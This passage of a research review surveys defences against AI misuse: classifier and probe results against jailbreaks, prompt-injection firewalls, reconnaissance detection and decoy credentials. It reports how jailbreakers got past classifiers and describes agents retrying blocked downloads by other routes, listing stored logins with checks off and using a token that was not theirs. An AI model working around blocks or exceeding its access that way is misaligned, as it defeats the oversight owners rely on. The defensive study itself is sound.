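Developers can train or tell any of the four designs to look for jailbreaks or for injected instructions. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and Google's probes for Gemini look for users trying to get forbidden help from the model. Products sold as prompt injection detectors look for commands in text that should contain only information, such as a web page. A detector's success at one of these jobs is poor evidence that it will succeed at the other, as Willison's example of the forwarded sales figures showed.

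### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained input and output classifiers to stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate training examples from the list, then added translated, paraphrased and disguised versions. To cover a new danger, developers can extend the list and generate more examples.

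The researchers then invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions even half as fully as a model without safeguards would. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level, so the classifiers let some harmful information through.

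This prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more selective version to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype but never attacked the version with the low refusal rate.

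The 2026 successor closed that gap. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first attacked the older design and found that people could get past it by linking the request and the answer in ways that neither classifier could see alone. An exchange classifier, which reads both together, was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To reduce that cost, the researchers added a cheaper classifier to screen exchanges first, then replaced it with a probe in the final version. The probe reads every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores.

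The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
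| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found only one high-risk jailbreak, too few to estimate a rate. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

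Those 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, and no tester found a single method that got the system to answer all eight questions. Such a result can't rule out a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, nobody in the paid programme found one for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also has government testers look for weaknesses. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4.

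Combining a probe with a classifier also works better than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers and found that the larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. The probe and the larger classifier therefore tended to miss different attacks, and averaging their scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

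### Probes on long inputs

An agent's context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, far longer than most chat messages. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how this affects probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe that averages its score over all the tokens fails, because one harmful sentence barely changes the average over an entire codebase. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score.

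They compared it with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge:

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 86.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Attacks inside long inputs | 0.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | 36.7% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Known jailbreak methods | 29.5% | 97.6% | 91.3% |
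| Attacks rewritten as stories | 52.4% | 57.5% | 79.4% |
| **False-alarm rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long inputs | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe worked on long inputs, even though the researchers trained it only on short ones. It still missed a quarter of the attacks that built up gradually and more than 40% of those rewritten as stories. The judge missed fewer of both kinds but flagged one in five harmless conversations about security. A firm whose staff do security work every day would struggle to use a check with that many false alarms.

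When the two were used together, the probe classified the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to the judge. With about 8% of cases going to the judge, the pair made fewer errors, weighted by seriousness, than either did alone. A cheaper setting still did better than the judge alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Their probes read only the input, so they can't detect whether Gemini went on to refuse.

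### A probe trained on agent sessions

The 93% figure comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at the AI developer Reflection AI, built a probe for the company's model Beam. The probe updates a running summary of the session at every token, so something the user wrote early on can affect how the probe scores a later tool call.

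Its training data came from 52,387 sessions, about half of them from real use and most of the rest from an automated attacker working against agents. A language model split each session into requests, actions and explanations, and further model calls labelled each piece harmful or harmless. Labelling the pieces separately matters because an attack session usually contains harmless material too, including the agent's refusals. A probe trained on whole-session labels can learn to detect that a session contains an attack without learning to locate the attack within it.

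Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, then tested the probe on 6,282 new sessions. It detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model acting as judge, detected 72.7% with its threshold set in the same way. Some of that gap is probably because the same process labelled the training and test sessions. The probe was trained on more than a million examples of how that process separates harmful from harmless, while the judge was given only a written policy.

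The harmless sessions in this test were hard to classify, and many resembled real attacks. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Judges that read whole sessions flagged at most 0.09%, but they reach a verdict only after a session ends, which is too late to stop an attack in it.

In one test session, a user told the agent that it was resuming a routine job to retire a billing system. The first message asked it to check which machines it could reach and list what it would wipe, and neither the probe nor Kimi K3 raised an alarm. A later message told the agent to overwrite the billing records so that nobody could recover them. The probe flagged that request, then the agent's reasoning and the command it wrote, while Kimi K3 flagged none of these. The probe's alarm came before the command could run, but only after the agent had done its reconnaissance.

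The researchers tested the probe on successful jailbreaks by replaying attacks from Gray Swan's automated attacker. The attacker's success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted only successes that the probe hadn't flagged by the end of the agent's turn. Most of the alarms came before the model started its answer. Of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour the attacker tried to obtain, it had at least one success for 77 without the probe and at least one unflagged success for 16 with it. The attacker had worked against Beam without the probe and had no chance to adjust, so these results show how well the probe catches existing attacks but not how long it would hold out against new ones.

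The probe also no longer outperformed the judges on single requests outside a session. On a public set of cyberattack requests, it detected 78.7% and flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions. The judges did better than the probe when the researchers allowed very few false alarms.

Running the probe on the same processors as the model reduced output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an extra processor for the probe, output fell by 0.6%. These delays include holding back each token until its score arrives, which an operator must do for the check to stop a tool call in time.

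False alarms can be a bigger drawback of detection than the computing power it requires. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests while it improves their accuracy. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, a gap between their scores roughly measures how much that decision affects performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's table shows a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. The safeguards can pass a flagged task to a weaker model instead of refusing it. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on that weaker model.

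### Firewalls around tool calls

Research on injected instructions usually measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent still completes its user's task, rather than how many alarms are raised.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a language model on each side of an agent's tools. One, the "Minimizer", removes private information that a tool doesn't need before the call runs. The other, the "Sanitizer", removes suspicious instructions from the tool's result before the agent reads it. Both know what the user asked for. The table gives results for an agent built on GPT-4o, on the AgentDojo test set:

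| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Existing injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The Sanitizer blocked every attack and lowered task completion by about nine points, which is close to the margin of error. Adding the Minimizer reduced completion by almost 16 more points with no measurable security gain, because the Sanitizer had already stopped all the attacks. In the clerk's office, a Minimizer might delete an account number required for a payment.

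Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't regard the zero as proof of security. They found bugs and weak attacks in the public test sets and concluded that a simple defence can get a perfect score on them too easily. On Agent Security Bench, another test set, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%, and some of the remaining successes were harmless tool calls that the benchmark counted as attacks.

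Unlike a detector, a Sanitizer cleans the text and lets the agent carry on, so nobody learns of the attempt unless the software records what it removed. With such a record, a firm could look for the same planted message in other inboxes.

### Stacked defences

If different checks miss different attacks, using several together should help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Composer*, tested this with 13 defences against injected instructions, alone and in ordered combinations of up to four. Their main experiment compared 65 combinations with an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each version attempted 40 tasks without an attack and 240 with one. Four of the results show the range:

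| Defences | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 15 seconds |
| Marks around outside text, and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 23 seconds |
| A check on each tool call, and a filter that removes commands from tool results | 50.0% | 0% | 935 seconds |
| The same check and filter, plus another kind of marking and a second filter | 5.0% | 0% | 11 seconds |

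The pair in the second row let through one attack in 240, completed only one task fewer than the undefended agent, and used 40% fewer tokens. The stack of four completed only two of 40 tasks. An agent that does so little is hard to misuse, so attack success alone makes the stack look like the safer choice.

Of the larger stack's 38 failures, the researchers attributed 30 to interactions between defences that didn't cause the same failure when used alone. Suppose a supplier's email asks the clerk to confirm an order, and the clerk tells the assistant to deal with it. A filter deletes the supplier's request because it looks like a command. The check on tool calls then blocks the assistant's reply because the remaining text gives no reason for one. The order goes unconfirmed even though both defences worked as intended.

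Some of this damage can be repaired. Chen and colleagues raised the large stack's completion rate from 5% to 35% by changing what each defence passed to the next, and still no attacks succeeded. They turned their repairs into rules and gave the rules to an AI coding agent, which applied them to six stacks it hadn't seen. Completion on those stacks rose from 85.4% to 100%.

When the researchers designed attacks for each stack, knowing its defences and their order, the extra defences didn't help. The pair and the stack of four each let 8% of the attacks through.

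### Attackers who adapt

Many defences that looked strong on fixed test sets have failed against attackers who adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, found this for all 12 defences it examined.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Even a detector that eventually fails can slow an attacker down. Testers spent 30 hours finding the one high-risk jailbreak for the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. The attacker may also get less from a successful jailbreak, because disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell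 from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Some disguises harm the answers much less than others, so a patient attacker may find one that has little effect on them.

Partial protection is more effective when an attacker needs many separate answers. The most successful tester of the original Constitutional Classifiers got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used that as a 60% chance of success at each step of a longer scientific process. If the steps are independent, the chance of full answers to all ten is about 0.6%. This offers little reassurance for an agent that can leak a file in one tool call, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

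Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Testers of Constitutional Classifiers++ sent close to 200,000 requests to get one high-risk success, and an ordinary account that had even a small fraction of that many requests blocked would stand out. The company serving the model can then suspend the account before the attacker finds a method that works. This doesn't help against an attacker who can practice privately on their own copy of the product or the detector.

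### From dangerous knowledge to ordinary tool use

Constitutional Classifiers work from a list of forbidden content. This approach suits weapons because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them. Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers only on a chatbot with preset questions, and did not establish how well the results apply to other uses.

A hijacked agent's tool calls may contain nothing forbidden, so a check needs information about what the user asked for, where the instruction came from and, for outgoing mail, whether the firm deals with the recipient. Some injection defences use part of this information. The Sanitizer receives the user's task, and one defence tested by Chen and colleagues compares each proposed tool call with that task. The results for completed tasks show that this comparison is difficult, since legitimate work often includes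 steps the user never mentioned.

Cyber misuse falls between these cases. Scanning a network or testing a password can be an attack or routine work for a security team, and the Gemini probes and judges raised most of their false alarms in this area. Alfano and colleagues dealt with this partly by training on sessions from real use, which were harder to classify than those their automated attacker produced. A detector tested only on artificial sessions may therefore look better than it is, especially if it has learned to recognise the kind of conversation rather than the attack.

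Their probe also detected harmful requests more reliably than harmful actions by the agent. When the user is the attacker, the probe can look for a harmful request. But the clerk asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, and the harmful instruction arrives in a tool result. The Reflection AI study covers misuse directed by the user, so its 93% detection rate doesn't apply to the clerk's assistant.

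## Can probing be told apart from ordinary work?

An agent starting a task lists files, reads the descriptions of its tools and retries commands that fail. An attacker who wants to know what the agent can reach would have it do the same things, so a single step seldom shows whether the agent is probing or doing ordinary work. Several products and research designs try to detect probing, but no published study appears to have measured how much they catch or how often they flag ordinary work by mistake.

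### The empty column in the kill-chain review

Schneier and colleagues sorted 21 classes of countermeasure by the stage of attack each addresses. They counted three for lateral movement, three for command and control, seven for the final action, and none for reconnaissance.

That result depends partly on how they assigned defences to stages. They describe behavioural monitoring as detecting departures from an agent's normal actions, but list it only under the final action. An assistant that suddenly searched thirty folders might depart from its normal behaviour just as clearly. They also list canary tokens, a kind of decoy data, only under the final action. They list limiting an agent's tools under lateral movement, although it also leaves an attacker less to find.

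The empty column therefore shows only that the reviewers knew of no defence designed for probing. This is unsurprising, since they had found reconnaissance in only one of 36 attacks, and researchers have had few real examples to design or test a defence against. Existing defences may still be of some use against probing.

### Alarms on programs and permissions

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that monitors agents running on Google's hosting platform. One detector raises an alarm when a process in the agent's environment runs a known reconnaissance tool that isn't normally part of the agent's workload. Google uses threat intelligence to identify these tools, which typically collect details such as network settings, running processes and attached file systems.

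Google Cloud rates this finding as medium severity. It advises responders to look for other findings from about the same time, because the cause may be poor practice by the agent's developers rather than an attack.

The detector is still in preview, and its data collector can take up to a minute to start, so it may miss an agent's first actions. It also detects only reconnaissance programs, so it would not catch the clerk's assistant searching the firm's folders through its normal file tool.

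The service also has a detector for port scanning, in which an agent tries many network addresses or entry points to see which respond. Another detector reports when an agent's account looks up its own permissions. It rates the lookup as low severity if the account was allowed to make it and high severity if it wasn't, which is sensible because a forbidden lookup is stronger evidence of probing.

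A third detector counts permission errors, much like David C's proposal to use failed tool calls as an early warning. It flags an agent that repeatedly gets these errors while trying to make changes across several services, so an attacker who only tries to read things might not trigger it. Google Cloud gives no detection or false-alarm rate for any of these detectors.

### Alarms on questions and replies

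Microsoft looks for reconnaissance in what people ask an agent. Its *Alerts for AI services* includes a preview alert for attempts to extract an agent's instructions, find out its capabilities or get around its safeguards. The company extended its threat protection to agents built on its Foundry platform in February 2026, just after the period Schneier and colleagues reviewed.

Microsoft rates its reconnaissance alert as low severity and its alert for a jailbreak attempt as medium. This seems right, because customers have ordinary reasons to ask what an assistant can do, and most of the public assistants in Akamai's study answered that question. Microsoft has another low-severity alert for an application that calls a tool in an unexpected way. It publishes no error rates for either of the low-severity alerts.

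A log rule can look for signs of probing in the agent's replies instead of in the prompts it receives. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that turns successful simulated attacks into rules for searching a system's logs. If a simulated attacker gets an agent to reveal its tool definitions, the program writes a rule that searches the agent's replies for typical tool names and the field labels used in such definitions.

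The rule checks the agent's reply because an attacker can ask for the tool definitions in many ways, some of which sound like a customer's question, but successful requests all produce similar text. The rule also doesn't flag requests that the agent refuses, which avoids some alarms but leaves no record of failed attempts.

Maiorano warns that the rule will flag documentation chatbots, which describe their tools on purpose, and suggests excluding them. The rule will probably also flag coding agents by mistake, since field labels such as "parameters" occur in ordinary program files. It would miss an agent that describes its tools in plain sentences without using any of the search terms. A hijacked agent like the clerk's assistant might not describe its tools at all.

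Maiorano tested three jailbreak rules from the same system on attacks not used to write them. Between them, the rules matched 30% of the prompts in one test set and 14% in another, as well as two of 26 harmless prompts. Maiorano did not test the rule for tool definitions this way.

### Harmless agents that behave like intruders

Security software has monitored office computers for intruders' behaviour for years, and coding agents now run on the same machines. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days in June 2026 when agents on customers' Windows computers triggered rules Sophos had written to catch human attackers.

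Some of these rules block an action, while others silently record it. Sophos sorted the hits from both kinds by MITRE ATT&CK category, counting distinct machines affected. Among the blocking rules, credential access made up 56.2% of the hits and execution (running programs or commands) made up 28.8%. The silent hits were mostly evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%). These labels describe what an intruder would be doing, but the agents were making network calls, starting other programs and writing command lines that resembled an intruder's.

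The most common credential alarm came from a rule against decrypting a browser's saved login data. In one case, a browser automation add-on had led Claude Code to do this. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right. In a case closer to reconnaissance, Claude Code listed the login entries stored in Windows while running with its permission checks turned off. Sophos would have sent that case to a human analyst even without other evidence.

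In another case, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website with a Windows utility that intruders often misuse. Sophos blocked the download. Codex tried again one second later with a small change, then tried several more variations. About ten minutes after the first attempt, it switched to a different Windows download tool, which Sophos also blocked.

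Sophos had thought this kind of switch could distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Harmless agents now do it routinely, so repeated failures are weaker evidence of probing. Counting blocked actions would have rated Codex as more suspicious than an intruder's agent that needed only one retry. The download address was better evidence of what Codex was doing than the number of attempts.

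Sophos, which sells security software, based this analysis on a one-week sample and calls it a first pass. The blocking hits mostly concern credentials and execution. Judging by the sizes of the larger categories, Discovery, the ATT&CK category closest to reconnaissance, made up at most about 4% of the blocking hits and 10% of the silent ones. Sophos doesn't report the number of agent sessions, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. It also couldn't establish the purpose of some actions, such as an attempt by the coding tool Cursor to place a script in the Windows startup folder.

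### Comparing actions with the task

A monitor that knows the user's request can ask whether the agent's actions serve it. AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, shows a language model the request and the agent's actions so far, then asks whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested it with two models on recorded sessions from AgentDojo and on a set of artificial sessions called AgentDrift:

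| Sessions | Model used by the monitor | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% |

With Sonnet 5.5, the monitor raised far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo but more on AgentDrift, so a stronger model didn't consistently reduce them. More importantly for reconnaissance, the test scored whole sessions, so a monitor that missed all the probing and flagged only the final theft would still get full credit.

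The sessions in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) include 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions containing something that resembles an attack. *DriftNet* (2026) gives two examples: a genuine security warning that an agent has to process, and an audit address that belongs to the user's own organisation.

The language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to check their labels misclassified these sessions. A simple statistical detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on agents' tool use and general behaviour also flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives, compared with 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions. The examples in *DriftNet* involve suspicious content rather than an agent exploring widely for a good reason, so a detector's false-alarm rate on debugging sessions could be quite different.

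Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that ignored tool names. It used ten measures, including session length, the variety of tools and the share of calls that change something. It flagged 79.5% of the attacked sessions and 28.4% of the harmless ones. Two of the measures, both based on the length of the text that tools returned, ranked sessions from new subject areas almost as well as all ten together, so the result is little evidence that unusually broad tool use is a sign of an attack.

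A short probe may also be harder to detect than a complete hijacking. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's basic detector caught 88.0% of attacks in which every later step served the attacker, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent served the attacker for one or two steps and then returned to its task. An agent that checks which folders it can open and then carries on with the user's work would look more like the second kind.

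### The same five calls

Suppose a firm has a coding agent that can read the files of its online shop and connect to its customer database. In one session, it makes five tool calls:

1. It lists the project's files.
2. It reads the configuration file.
3. It lists the names of the stored access keys.
4. It tries to open the customer database, and the database refuses.
5. It tries again with a second account named in the configuration file, and succeeds.

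The agent might be debugging. The shop failed to send last night's invoices, and these calls show that the account used for the job has lost its access. Or a planted instruction might have hijacked the agent to find a way into the database. The calls, arguments and results could be identical, so a check that reads only those five calls can't separate the two sessions. Three further facts could:

| Extra fact | Debugging agent | Hijacked agent |
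|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Find out why the invoices failed | Label the new bug reports |
| Where the instruction came from | The developer's own message | A bug report written by an outsider |
| What follows | The agent tells the developer which account lost access | The agent copies customer records into a public comment |

The user's request is available before the first call and takes little computation to check. To see how much it can help, suppose the five calls occur in half of all hijacked sessions. If they also occur in a quarter of harmless debugging sessions, they only double the odds of an attack when they appear during debugging. If they occur in one in 200 harmless sessions spent labelling bug reports, they multiply the odds by 100 when they appear during that task.

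A vague request removes much of that advantage. If the developer had asked the agent to fix whatever it could in the new bug reports, reading the configuration file would fit the task in both sessions. The request also helps less when the user is the attacker, as in the espionage campaign, because probing is then part of the task.

In the hijacking case, the origin of the instruction is better evidence but harder to establish. The software can record which texts the model had read before each tool call, but not which text led to the call. AlignmentCheck doesn't receive the text that tools return, so it never receives the planted instruction.

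Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe a defence called MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's task masked and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. When the request to investigate the invoices is hidden, the debugging agent should have little reason to open the database, but the hijacked agent may still try because the bug report tells it to. However, an honest bug report can also ask someone to check a database setting, so a call prompted by an outsider isn't necessarily hostile.

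The actions that follow probing are often the clearest evidence of it, but they may come too late. A check could hold the public comment before the agent posts it, but that would detect the theft rather than the reconnaissance. An attacker could also end the session after the fifth call and use the information another day.

### Rules about what follows a probe

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to use the next step before an attack finishes. It covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and assigns each tool call to one of six attack stages. The signs of the first stage, reconnaissance, are requests for the tool list, calls with few arguments and quick trials of several tools.

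One rule warns a person when access to sensitive data directly follows reconnaissance. Another blocks the agent from sending data out soon after reading it. In one example, an attacker has an agent list its tools, read stored credentials, read the settings for remote logins and send the results to an outside address. The first rule would issue its warning when the agent reads the credentials, and the second would block the agent from sending the results.

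The first of these signs is common in harmless sessions. Narayan and colleagues explain that software using the protocol normally asks which tools are available when a user makes a request. An agent that then opens a confidential file for a good reason could match the warning rule.

The design's banking example has a similar problem. The agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. The design treats the balance check as reconnaissance, warns when the agent adds the payee and blocks the transfer. But a clerk paying a new supplier would need the agent to make the same four calls. The new payee's account number and who supplied it would be more useful evidence than the order of the calls.

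Narayan and colleagues intend their rules to match attacks and not harmless work, but they haven't built the system. They worked through five published or illustrative attacks by hand and chose example values for the features. They report no detection or false-alarm rates and plan to test the design on multi-turn sessions.

### The missing measurement

Measurements are lacking partly because suitable data is lacking. Narayan and colleagues found no existing benchmark with labelled sessions in which innocent-looking calls build up to an attack. AgentDrift, published two months later, labels each of its 71,024 steps as harmless, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. A hijacked agent that lists folders therefore gets the same label as one that mails out their contents. Researchers could train a detector on these labels and still not know whether it recognised the probing.

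*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses a design that would suit a test of reconnaissance. Its 216 sessions, which average about five steps, form 108 pairs. The two sessions in each pair share a task, a computer environment and their opening steps, but in one the agent stays on task, while in the other it drifts off task from a marked step onwards. A detector therefore can't succeed merely by recognising that attacks came from a different kind of task or environment.

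A similar test for reconnaissance would need a label for each reconnaissance step and harmless sessions in which agents explore just as widely. It would also have to count an alarm as a success only if it came during the reconnaissance. A score for the whole session would count Alfano and colleagues' billing example as a detection, even though their probe first raised an alarm after the reconnaissance was over.

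A firm can estimate its false-alarm rate by silently running a rule for detecting probing on its agents' normal work and checking a sample of the alarms. To estimate the detection rate, it would also have to stage attacks, including some by people who know how the rule works.

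## Do decoy tools and credentials expose an attacker?

Probing is hard to tell from ordinary work because both use the same tools and files. A decoy is a fake tool, file or credential that ordinary work doesn't need. If nobody has a good reason to touch it, a single touch is strong evidence of an attack and can trigger an alarm while the attacker is still looking around.

Decoys are much older than AI agents. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues) traces honeypots, which are entire decoy systems, back to at least the 1980s. Defenders use some honeypots to study attackers and others, often called canaries, to discover a break-in sooner.

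A decoy can be useful even if it misses most attacks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, and three of those attacks and one harmless session touch a decoy. Three of the four alarms, or 75%, are then real. In the earlier example, where a check flagged 2% of harmless sessions, about 4% of alarms were real. A decoy's value therefore depends heavily on how rarely harmless agents touch it.

### Inside the agent or on the network

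To catch a hijacked agent, a firm can put decoys among the agent's own tools or in the text its model reads. The clerk's employer might give the assistant a fake tool for exporting staff records. To catch an attacking agent, a firm can put fake servers, login pages or access keys on its network, because it doesn't control that agent and sees only the requests the agent sends.

The model usually reads all its tool definitions at the start of a session, so only a call to a decoy tool can raise an alert. With a decoy password, the defender can raise an alert when an agent opens the file containing it or wait until the agent tries to log in with it. The login attempt is stronger evidence of an attack, but it comes later.

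### The claim of perfect precision

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adapts techniques from other fields, including the honeypot, to detect prompt injection. Its detector looks for five fake tools whose names suggest powerful access, such as an administrator's command line. Operators can add these tools, which do nothing, to the agent's list, or choose other names for the decoys. The detector raises an alarm if the agent calls a decoy or if the incoming text mentions one by name.

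Munirathinam argues that any call to a decoy tool confirms an indirect injection with "one hundred percent precision" because no harmless request leads to these tools, but didn't measure the precision. The supporting evidence is 20 unit tests, which check that the code recognises a decoy's name in the formats that different agent frameworks use. The paper's main evaluation leaves out this detector because testing it would require recorded tool calls, and the test sets contain only text.

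A harmless agent could call a decoy by mistake. Models choose tools by their names and descriptions, and *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), citing guidance from Anthropic, reports that they choose wrongly especially often when tools have similar names. An agent that has failed to restart a server with the proper tool might try the administrator's command line next. Agents can also be too eager. American Bazaar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used a GitHub access token that wasn't its own during tests.

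People can cause false alarms too. A curious user might ask the assistant to open its debugging console, and an authorised tester might call every tool on the list. The firm may want to know about both, but neither is an indirect injection. The alarm on names is even weaker, because the clerk could set it off by asking for a summary of an article about the detector.

Testing the claim would take many harmless sessions, because even if no agent calls a decoy in *n* independent ones, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A firm would therefore need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, one session in 1,000 were an attack and half of attacks triggered a decoy, about 83% of alarms would be real, which is very good for a security alarm.

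*AI agents are already exploring your network*, an SC Media commentary by the security engineer Harshad Kadam, describes decoy tools on servers that agents connect to. Automated scanners and AI-driven clients called the decoys within minutes, and no legitimate workflow did, though Kadam gives no counts. Kadam accepts that a single call could come from a badly configured client and suggests waiting until the agent also touches a planted credential. In Kadam's view, only an attack would explain an agent touching both.

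### Decoy credentials in the model's context

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) put decoy credentials in the text an agent's model reads, then scanned the model's answers for them. The scan flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts. It caught 30% of single-message attacks, but only 6% of 50 artificial conversations in which the agent leaked information slowly over 20 turns.

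In a smaller test, the scan recognised a leaked decoy 99% of the time, so most of the misses probably came from attacks where the answer contained no recognisable decoy. The scan also didn't cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool, which is a serious gap for an assistant that can send mail.

Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for an attacker who takes one credential at random:

chance of an alarm = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

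Here k is the number of decoys, m the number of real credentials the model can see, and β the share of leaked decoys that the scan misses. With three decoys, one real credential and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detection is about 74%. It falls if anything in the context reveals which credential is real. In the prototype, the software that runs the tools therefore handles the real credentials.

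### Decoy keys and automatic revocation

In November 2026, Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* tested decoys against agents in four experiments. One experiment included a control with the same repairs but no decoys. The target was a mock web service holding invented records. An agent needed a key to export the records, and a debug page exposed the real key.

The first experiment left the debug page open and put decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a fake key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked the service three times: once with fixed decoys, once with decoys that produced endless false leads, and once with no decoys. In both runs with decoys, it took the real key from the debug page and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. In the run without decoys, it found the key but tried the wrong export address until time ran out. One run per setup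 is too few to estimate how often an agent would avoid the decoys, but these runs show that an agent with a working route may not need to explore.

The second experiment put the decoy on that route. Qwen3.5, a model with 4 billion parameters, attacked the service in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions:

| Debug page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the agent blocked |
|---|---|---|
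| Gives away the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a decoy key, and using it blocks the agent | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped every export, so the decoy could not lower the number of exports further. With only 20 sessions per condition, the true export rate under either defence could still be as high as 16%. The decoy did help with detection. Nineteen agents used the fake key, and the gateway in front of the service blocked each of them for 15 minutes. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but submitted a key that the gateway didn't recognise, then ran out of turns.

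A firm should probably expect a lower rate than 19 out of 20, because Ghifiardi told the agents where to find the debug page. The experiment also didn't test a simple alert on requests for the closed page, which might have identified the same agents without a decoy.

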